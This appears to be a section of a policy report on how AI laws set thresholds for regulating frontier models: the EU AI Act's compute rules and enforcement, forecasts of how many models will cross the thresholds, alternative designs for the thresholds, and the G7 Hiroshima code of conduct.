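A provider can also concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. In its view, the risk remains and the provider has to keep managing it. The 2023 US executive order treated safeguards the same way.

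A provider that contests the classification must still meet its duties in the meantime. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. The Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change substantially or if the provider misled it.

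This procedure becomes more important as the frontier rises further above the 10^25 threshold. If the leading models took 50 times the threshold compute, a developer whose model took only twice the threshold could reasonably argue that its model was far behind them. But the presumption would still apply, so the developer would have to notify the Commission, assemble its evidence and meet the full duties while it waited for a decision. For a small company, that could cost more than accepting the classification.

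### The duties

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build products on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that look for weaknesses and misuse;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
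- record serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The risks to consider include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Serious incidents include the theft of a model's parameters and cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

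The duty to assess and reduce risks lasts for the model's lifecycle, which the Commission interprets as beginning with the large pre-training run. Later versions that the same provider trains from that run count as the same model, so an update doesn't reset the compute count.

A provider that publishes its model's parameters under a free licence is normally exempt from the documentation duties and the need for an EU representative, but not if the model poses systemic risk. A licence is too restrictive to qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users.

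The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market.

### The lower line at 10^23

The Commission uses a second number to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its indicative criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission's consultation draft in spring 2025 had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because it had based the draft partly on small models that academic groups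 and non-profits had trained only for research.

The new figure is roughly the compute that developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The Commission illustrates it with eight unnamed models, two of which show why it counts operations instead of parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another with only 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

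The criterion can misclassify specialised models. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations appears to qualify because it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because it can do only one kind of task. A model that only plays chess doesn't meet the criterion, however much compute was used to train it. Whether a model counts as general-purpose depends on its actual generality, even when the criterion gives a different result.

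### Which operations count

For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
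| Earlier training of any existing model whose weights the developer builds on or merges | Training the teacher model in distillation |
| Other computation that directly changes the parameters | Training a separate reward model, which scores the main model's attempts |
| | Experiments that only taught the staff better methods |

Synthetic data is training material that another model has written, and the rule on discarded samples can matter a great deal. Suppose a company has Llama 3.1 405B write 20 trillion tokens, keeps the best 2 trillion, and uses them to train a model with 20 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter to write a token and six to learn from one, the costs are:

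Generating the data: 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations

Training the small model: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 2.4 × 10^23 operations

The total is about 1.6 × 10^25, so the law presumes that this fairly small model poses systemic risk, even though the training run used compute equal to only 2.4% of the threshold. If the company had kept every token it generated and stopped at 2 trillion, the total would have been about 1.9 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The compute that Meta used to train Llama doesn't count in either case.

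The European rule therefore catches some distilled models that American laws based on a model's own training would probably miss. However, a company could apparently avoid counting the compute used to generate its synthetic data by publishing the data. The Commission exempts publicly available synthetic data because a developer that collects public data may be unable to tell which parts of it a model wrote.

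A provider must document its assumptions whether it estimates total compute from its chips or from the model's design. All operations count equally regardless of numerical precision, so training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic does not lower the total. With a permitted error of 30%, a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations may have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. If an estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, an acceptable error could put the true figure on the other side of the threshold, so a cautious provider would presumably notify the Commission.

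### Companies that modify somebody else's model

Thousands of companies adapt existing models, but the Act does not define when one of them becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission treats a company as one only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used for the original model.

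Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a third is about 1.27 × 10^25. A company that continues the training on new text uses 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 operations for each token. It would reach the limit after about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the 15.6 trillion Meta used.

| New training data | Compute for the modification | Share of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens | 4.9 × 10^24 | 13% | Not a provider |
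| 6 trillion tokens | 1.46 × 10^25 | 38% | Provider of a model with systemic risk |

In the second case the company must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. Its technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification.

If the company could neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model took to train, a fixed limit would replace the relative one. For an original with systemic risk, this limit is a third of 10^25 operations, or 3.3 × 10^24. The 2-trillion-token modification exceeds it, so the same work would make the company a provider. Developers who keep their training compute secret can therefore create legal duties for their customers.

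The Commission set the limit for modifications at a third of the original model's compute because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number would have covered minor changes to large models and left out major changes to small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the limit, and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

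The rule seems to leave a gap just below the main threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the first company never crossed the threshold itself, and the second used only 22% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the indicative test. It is therefore unclear whether either would have to notify the Commission. The Commission could still argue that the modification was significant or consider designating the model.

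### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for models with systemic risk in a few lines, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail. Independent experts drafted the code after wide consultation, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for providers of models with systemic risk.

A company that follows this chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework, its plan for handling systemic risk, and uses it to assess each model's dangers and decide how to reduce them. The assessment has to consider what the model can do autonomously as well as what it can tell a user. The framework must also establish who inside the company is responsible, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers. Under the Code, companies must allocate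 four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an article on the Arabic-language news site Arab48. Meta refused to sign, PPC Land reported in 2025.

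A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce a fine because of the commitments they have carried out. Other companies must show that they comply in another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory that opts out of one chapter loses these advantages for that chapter. The Code is voluntary in that companies can comply with the Act in other ways, whereas a company that declines the reviews in President Trump's June order has no underlying duty to meet.

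### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but it was not until 2 August 2026 that the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, and that the office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. More recently, the office has been asking experts how to conduct "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

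The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

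Accounts of the requests differ on their date and subject matter. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents model providers in the EU and dealt with the AI Office directly. He adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's more detailed account links that number to questions about copyright and training data, so Arab48 may have merged the two sets of questions.

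A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law. If the company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. By early December 2026, it appears to have published no list, no designation and no decision on a contested classification. The Commission has probably received notifications, since providers that were already training models above the threshold had to notify it by mid-August 2025. But outsiders cannot tell which models these concern, or whether any provider has persuaded the Commission that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. Unlike the American order of June 2026, the EU's rules include a public threshold and a public procedure, but the EU has so far been almost as opaque about which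 models they cover.

### Research on the test

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, ran a pool of outside experts on classification from September 2024 to June 2025. The pool developed practical methods for deciding which models are general-purpose and which might pose systemic risk, and its advice informed the guidelines (European Commission, 2025). Its six reports include a study of compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues and a proposed framework for categorising general-purpose models.

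*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left the presumption at 10^25. By early December, the Commission had apparently made no public proposal to change it.

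## What can be done when a fixed threshold goes out of date?

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more unremarkable models, and as training methods improve, it misses more dangerous ones. Raising the threshold exempts more unremarkable models but also misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, an April 2025 paper by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, gives median forecasts of 165 released models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The counts below are cumulative, with 90% intervals in brackets.

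| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute developers use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure is an average of a published forecast (3.4-fold) and the past growth of training compute (6.3-fold), with weights they admit are subjective. They assume that 40% of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, with about 90% going to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They then run 1,000 simulations, each of which draws models at random until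 the compute runs out.

The method did well for 2024, a year not used to fit the trends. It gave a median of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had counted 24. However, the simulation was given the size of that year's largest model. The 90% intervals also contain the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is weaker evidence because the trends were fitted partly to data from those years.

The forecast relies on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so the medians are probably too low. They are also not counts of the models that any law covers. For example, the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to a model offered only in China, but it can apply to a company that heavily modifies somebody else's model. Since one developer may release several models, the number of regulated companies should grow more slowly than the number of models.

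Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It projects more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so an error in the data would affect both.

Actual counts are lower than forecast. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with an estimated 10^25 operations or more, and another 22 that might be above 10^25. Two of the 33, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. The list stops in mid-2025 and omits Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere estimates at about 5 × 10^26. So there were probably at least three models above 10^26 in 2025, compared with a median forecast of seven.

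This doesn't refute the forecast, because the list leaves out half a year and developers disclose little. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, and in tests these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Public data can't show whether the number of models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 is closer to 12 or to 38.

### What a run at each threshold costs

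In 2024 Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out what the two thresholds meant in money. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed Nvidia H100 chips that rent for $2 an hour, use 8-bit arithmetic and run at 40% of their peak, or about 8 × 10^14 operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

He added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought the cost to $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25. The earlier examples of Aster, Birch and Cedar assume 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs half as fast, so the same run costs twice as much before the allowance for failures.

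Clark's figures are consistent with the reported cost of one real model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that training it took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $37 million at Clark's rate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

These figures are out of date, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent estimate for 2026. If the compute a dollar buys has kept doubling every two years, the same runs would now cost about $4 million and $44 million. This is a rough guide, since chip rental prices may not have followed that trend.

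Clark expected the EU to end up regulating far more companies than it had planned, because many had already spent $10 million on a training run and very few had spent $100 million. His point gets stronger as computing gets cheaper, because a threshold that only rich companies could reach in 2024 is coming within reach of well-funded start-ups, whose models may be well behind the best.

### Letting an authority change the number

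The obvious remedy is to let somebody update the threshold. Lawmakers have given this power to different bodies, with different limits.

| Law | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up or down | No fixed formula |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, on the advice of a state agency | Up or down | Advice every year |
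| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency | Up or down | From January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | The Commerce Department | Up only | Review at least every two years |

The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions, but only the legislature can change them, by passing a new law. SB 1047 would have let an agency reset the compute threshold, but its other test, a training cost of $100 million, was fixed in the statute.

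The best argument for such powers is that a commission or agency can react quickly, without a full legislative process. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper arguing for an international ability to pause AI development, points out that better training methods would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete.

Periodic updates to a threshold may still be too slow to keep up with the number of models that cross it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and review it periodically. According to Kumar and Manning's median projections, raising it at the end of 2026 would cut the number of models above the threshold from 77 to 24. By the end of 2028 the number would be back up to 81, so the tenfold increase would offset only about two years of growth.

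US rulemaking procedures add further delays. Rules usually go through a public comment period. The White House's regulatory office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically takes several more months, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Congress can shorten the process or set a deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a higher threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication.

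Raising a threshold may not be enough, because the measure it uses can also become obsolete, as happened with American controls on supercomputer exports. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly to avoid harming the American computer industry. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

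Training compute could also become outdated as a measure, since changing the threshold would still leave out the compute a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists other techniques that researchers have identified for building a frontier-level model while staying under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models and expanding a model after its initial training. The EU's counting rules already cover some of this reuse. To cover the rest, an authority would need the power to change what it measures as well as the threshold.

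### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act, as filed in the House of Representatives, would let an under secretary of commerce "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but it gives no power to lower them. At least every two years, the under secretary would have to decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

This limit conflicts with the bill's own instructions. The under secretary must set each threshold at the level most likely to cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. If algorithms improve, the right level may well be lower. At the middle estimates of progress, a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years. The under secretary could report that developers far below the threshold had become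 dangerous, but could then only ask Congress for a new law.

The sponsors may have had good reasons, though the bill doesn't state them. A threshold that can only rise assures small developers that an agency will not extend the law to them, and leaves any expansion to elected representatives. The number of models above 10^26 will also probably grow quickly, so officials are more likely to have too many models to supervise than too few.

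The courts are another possible reason. The Supreme Court has become less willing to let agencies make major policy decisions, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a very broad power to define frontier models could run into constitutional limits. But it also suggests that Congress can reduce this risk by granting the power explicitly and giving meaningful guidance on its use. The FRONTIER Act already contains such guidance, so a power to lower the thresholds would probably be defensible too. Congress could make that power harder to use than the power to raise them, for example by requiring a published finding of danger and a longer notice period.

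### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

A law could define frontier models relative to the largest existing one, so that the threshold moves without a new vote. In the version Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator would note the compute of the largest existing model at the start of each quarter. For the next three months, the rules would apply to any new model that took at least a tenth as much.

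With Grok 4 as the largest known model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If another developer then trained a model using five times as many operations, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26.

A threshold set relative to the largest model would keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest each year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold keeps growing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

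The steadiness comes largely from the forecast's assumptions. In the middle case, the largest model uses about 16% of a year's training compute, so all models together use about 6.3 times as much as the largest. About 90% of that, or 5.7 times the largest, goes to models within a factor of ten of it. If these models are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, their average size is 39% of the largest:

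5.7 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 15 models

No term in this calculation changes from year to year, so the result can't change much. The actual number varied more. It was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The 90% intervals for later years are also wide, together spanning 6 to 35 models, and Epoch AI considers anything from 3 to 56 such models plausible in 2030. A relative threshold should still keep the number far more stable than a fixed one would, but regulators can't count on a particular workload.

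Governments could replace a fixed threshold with a ranking. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as a frontier model if it was among the ten that had used the most training compute when it came out. This limits how many models can qualify at any one time, but whether a developer is covered then depends on how much compute its competitors use.

The same dependence affects any relative threshold. A single very large training run raises the threshold for everyone, even if the resulting model is no more capable than others. Grok 4 used about five times GPT-5's training compute but performed no better. GPT-5, which took roughly 10^26 operations, would be above a threshold set at a tenth of Grok 4's compute but below one set at a third.

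Developers also need to know where the threshold is, but companies often keep their training compute secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the resulting threshold. The regulator would still have to trust or check the largest figure, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing compute regime has an independent technical way to verify what developers report. The calculation might also miss a secret run in another country.

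The most serious objection is that a model doesn't become safer when someone else trains a larger one. Cedar's model, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, would be above a threshold of 5 × 10^25 but would fall outside the rules if the threshold rose to 2.5 × 10^26. This makes sense if the purpose is to examine unfamiliar models, since regulators would by then have seen many like Cedar's. If the purpose is to control a particular weapon-making ability, the rules would stop applying just as the ability became common. Kumar and Manning themselves say the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

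### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law should apply to large AI developers, whichever models they train. They suggest covering companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the paper shortly after Ball joined the White House science office.

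Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a powerful AI system may now combine several models with other software and use a great deal of compute when it runs, so the training compute of any one model reveals less about the whole. Model-based criteria also go out of date, and they doubt that regulators could update them easily. They expect a company's total spending to identify the leading developers for longer, because it doesn't depend on how those companies build their models.

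Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers come from how a company behaves. An employee might sabotage an internal system that safety depends on, or a company might fail to protect a secret training method that would help a rival or a hostile state. A law that covers only finished models could miss both. American law already regulates whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that make frontier systems. They think regulation at this stage should mainly help the government and the public understand the risks, which is easier if officials can look at everything a developer does.

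A spending test also covers work that a training threshold leaves out. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leading developers use much of their compute on experiments to find the best training methods. These methods let them build better models with less compute.

A threshold based on a company's spending can miss a small company with a dangerous model. One of the thresholds Anthropic has suggested is $1 billion a year in AI spending. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs roughly $44 million at 2026 prices, less than 5% of that amount. A company that copies published methods doesn't need to repeat the experiments that led to them, and one that distils another developer's model needs even less money.

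The hardware for such runs is widely available. In an article on who uses the world's AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A rule for the top five would therefore leave a lot of computing capacity unwatched. Most of that capacity probably serves other purposes, so the estimate doesn't show that small developers are training frontier models.

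Supporters can reply that new dangers should appear first at the largest developers, where regulators would learn about them before smaller companies caught up. This is a good argument for regulating those developers first, but the rules still wouldn't apply to a small company once it caught up.

A company could also try to avoid the rules by moving its riskiest work into a new firm. Laws such as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the revenue or spending of affiliates, which addresses subsidiaries the company still controls, but not start-ups that departing employees set up on their own or unrelated buyers of the model's weights. A legislature could require anyone who acquires a covered developer's weights to take on that developer's obligations, but then the law would again be regulating models.

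A spending threshold can also cover companies that aren't developing anything close to a frontier model, such as a carmaker that spends $1 billion on driver assistance. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude such narrow systems from their proposal, but someone would then have to decide which spending counts as frontier AI research. A dollar threshold also goes out of date, because a fixed sum buys more computing each year.

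The American laws and bills include only part of the idea. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply their financial tests only above 10^26 operations, so they do not cover Cedar despite its $12 billion of AI spending. A law that applied to any developer meeting either a spending test or the compute threshold would cover Cedar even if its models became more efficient every year.

### Testing what models can do

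A capability threshold avoids the problem of compute figures going out of date. A law that covers any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon applies whether training took 10^26 operations or 10^23.

Developers already use capability thresholds voluntarily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which each require stronger security and tighter limits on release when a model reaches a set capability. The paper proposes using the same tests to decide which customers may have access to a capability, a question existing frameworks and laws mostly leave open.

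The main difficulty is still that most tests have to wait for a finished model, which employees may already be using internally. Testing unfinished versions at intervals during training gives developers some warning, but it can miss abilities that appear only after later tuning or when users connect the model to other tools.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects evaluations as the main threshold for another reason: they can't account for every risk an advanced system might pose. A compute threshold can at least cover a model whose dangers regulators haven't thought to test for.

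Tests also go out of date, because a benchmark that every leading model passes no longer distinguishes frontier models from the rest. This is presumably one reason the EU AI Act lets the Commission add new benchmarks. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's reports for the Commission examined safety benchmarks and a model's reach as possible criteria alongside compute.

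Then someone has to decide which models to test. Requiring every developer to run expensive safety tests would burden thousands of small companies and university groups whose models are obviously harmless. Limiting the requirement to large models or large companies brings back the problem of setting a threshold.

### Combining the remedies

Compute and spending thresholds work well together if meeting either one brings a developer under the law. The spending test covers a developer that spends heavily but trains efficiently, and the compute test covers one that has spent little overall but trains one very large model. Both tests can apply before a model exists. Capability tests can then determine which safeguards each model needs. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to take this second step. Their safety frameworks must include thresholds for dangerous capabilities and an outside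 assessment of the risk of exceeding them.

A relative threshold is better suited to expensive duties, such as outside audits, than to basic reporting. A regulator with enough staff to supervise 15 audits a year could reserve them for models close to the largest, while still requiring a notification and a short report from the developer of every model above a fixed threshold. As the frontier advanced, Cedar's model would no longer be audited, but the regulator would still know about it. The fixed threshold would need occasional adjustment, and the responsible authority should be able to raise or lower it. Even so, the authority would act only after noticing a change, and could be a year or more late.

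None of these combinations reliably covers a small, independent developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Such a developer would be below the compute and spending thresholds, and a capability test would identify the model only if someone ran the test. The EU's power to designate individual models below 10^25 FLOP is the closest existing solution, but the Commission must first find out that the model exists. A government could look for dangerous models with public weights by downloading and testing the most capable ones, although others could already have downloaded them.

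## What did the G7 Hiroshima process ask of developers, and why does it set no compute threshold?

The G7 asked developers of the most advanced AI systems to test those systems, protect them from theft and publish what the systems can do. Developers who ignore the request face no penalty. Unlike the EU and the Biden administration, the G7 set no compute threshold for deciding which systems count as the most advanced.

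### From the Hiroshima summit to the code of conduct

G7 leaders started the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, as generative AI products spread quickly. In September their digital and technology ministers promised principles for organisations that develop, deploy or use "advanced AI systems, in particular foundation models and generative AI" (quoted in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023).

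On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed two voluntary documents. The shorter, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, sets out eleven principles. *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns them into eleven actions and adds most of the practical detail.

Japan consulted the public on the draft principles from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*. The final text came out on 30 October, six days before the consultation closed, so the public had little time to comment before the principles were final.

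In December the ministers combined the two documents with plans for joint projects and a report on generative AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly wealthy democracies. The package, described in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025), also included the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. This document extends the eleven principles to everyone involved with AI, as far as their role and capacity allow.

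### Which systems the code covers

The principles and the code both address organisations working on the "most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". The ministers' September wording had covered advanced systems in general, so adding "most" narrowed the category.

The G7 gave no compute threshold, benchmark score or list of models, and it named nobody to decide doubtful cases. It also left open whether "most advanced" refers to the best models of October 2023 or the best models at any given time. The second reading is more natural, because the G7 calls both texts living documents.

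Cedar, the hypothetical company whose model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, would have to judge for itself whether the code applied. If the company decided its model was not advanced enough, no authority could overrule it. The G7 also invites universities, civil society groups and public bodies to endorse the code, although few of them could afford to train a frontier model.

### The eleven actions

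| Purpose | Actions | What the G7 asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling risks | 1, 2 and 5 | Test systems before and after release, fix weaknesses, and publish a risk management policy |
| Informing others | 3 and 4 | Report publicly on capabilities and limits, and share information about incidents |
| Preventing theft | 6 | Protect model weights, algorithms, servers and data |
| Handling content and data | 7 and 11 | Help people recognise AI-generated content, and protect personal data and intellectual property |
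| Serving wider goals | 8, 9 and 10 | Pay for safety research, work on problems such as climate change, and help develop technical standards |

The code's most detailed advice is on testing. Under the code, developers should combine their own tests with independent outside ones, run them in secure environments, and repeat them at several points in a system's life, particularly before release. The risks to examine include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a single event that could set off a chain reaction harming a whole city. The list also includes discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, which models far below the frontier can cause too.

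The G7 asks developers to watch for misuse and new weaknesses after release. It also encourages them to keep records of incidents and to consider rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

The G7 made a looser request about reporting incidents to others, asking developers to "work towards" sharing information with each other, governments, researchers and civil society. This information includes evaluation results, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The G7 set no deadline, did not define an incident and created no office to receive reports. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a report to the state within 15 days.

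The G7 also asked developers to publish a report on every significant new release, covering their safety evaluations, the limits on appropriate use, and the results of red-teaming. It didn't explain which releases are significant.

The G7 asked developers to protect model weights by keeping them in a secure environment, limiting who has access, and having a programme for detecting disloyal employees. It did not specify how capable an attacker these measures should withstand. President Biden's order, signed the same day, asked companies specifically about their protection against sophisticated attackers.

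The code also contains one apparent prohibition, that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. Read literally, this could rule out some frontier models that companies now release with safeguards, but the G7 provided no way to measure whether a risk is substantial.

### Why the G7 left out a threshold

No G7 member appears to have explained publicly why the texts contain no compute threshold. The G7's stated aims fit the omission, but they are reasons for flexible wording in general, and none mentions compute. The G7 wanted developers to act in proportion to risk, and it accepted that jurisdictions would apply the texts differently. It presented the code as guidance for developers while governments worked on more lasting and detailed rules. In their October statement, the G7 leaders promised to review both documents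 to keep up with rapidly changing technology.

Any further explanation is inference, but the simplest is that the members had no common threshold to adopt. The United States published its threshold on the same day as the code, and the EU had not yet agreed on one. To set a threshold, the G7 would have had to settle a question that several members were still debating at home.

A compute threshold is also less necessary in a voluntary code. The code carries no penalties, so it matters less whether a company can tell exactly if the code covers it.

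A third possibility is that the G7 wanted many organisations to take part. Either the American or the European threshold would have excluded nearly every developer at the time, which would have made little sense for a code that universities and public bodies were supposed to endorse.

Research on how the code works in practice supports this explanation only indirectly, because it describes benefits of the open wording without proving that the drafters intended them. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, a paper on the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 companies that had reported on how they follow the code. Some said that its vagueness allowed more organisations to participate. The abstract definition had also accommodated better small models, AI agents, and systems that look up documents before they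 answer.

The American threshold shows that at least one G7 member had no objection in principle to using compute. The discussion continued after the code, and in 2024 the OECD consultation *Seeking your views* asked the public whether compute thresholds were appropriate for advanced AI and what requirements should apply above them.

### The OECD reporting framework

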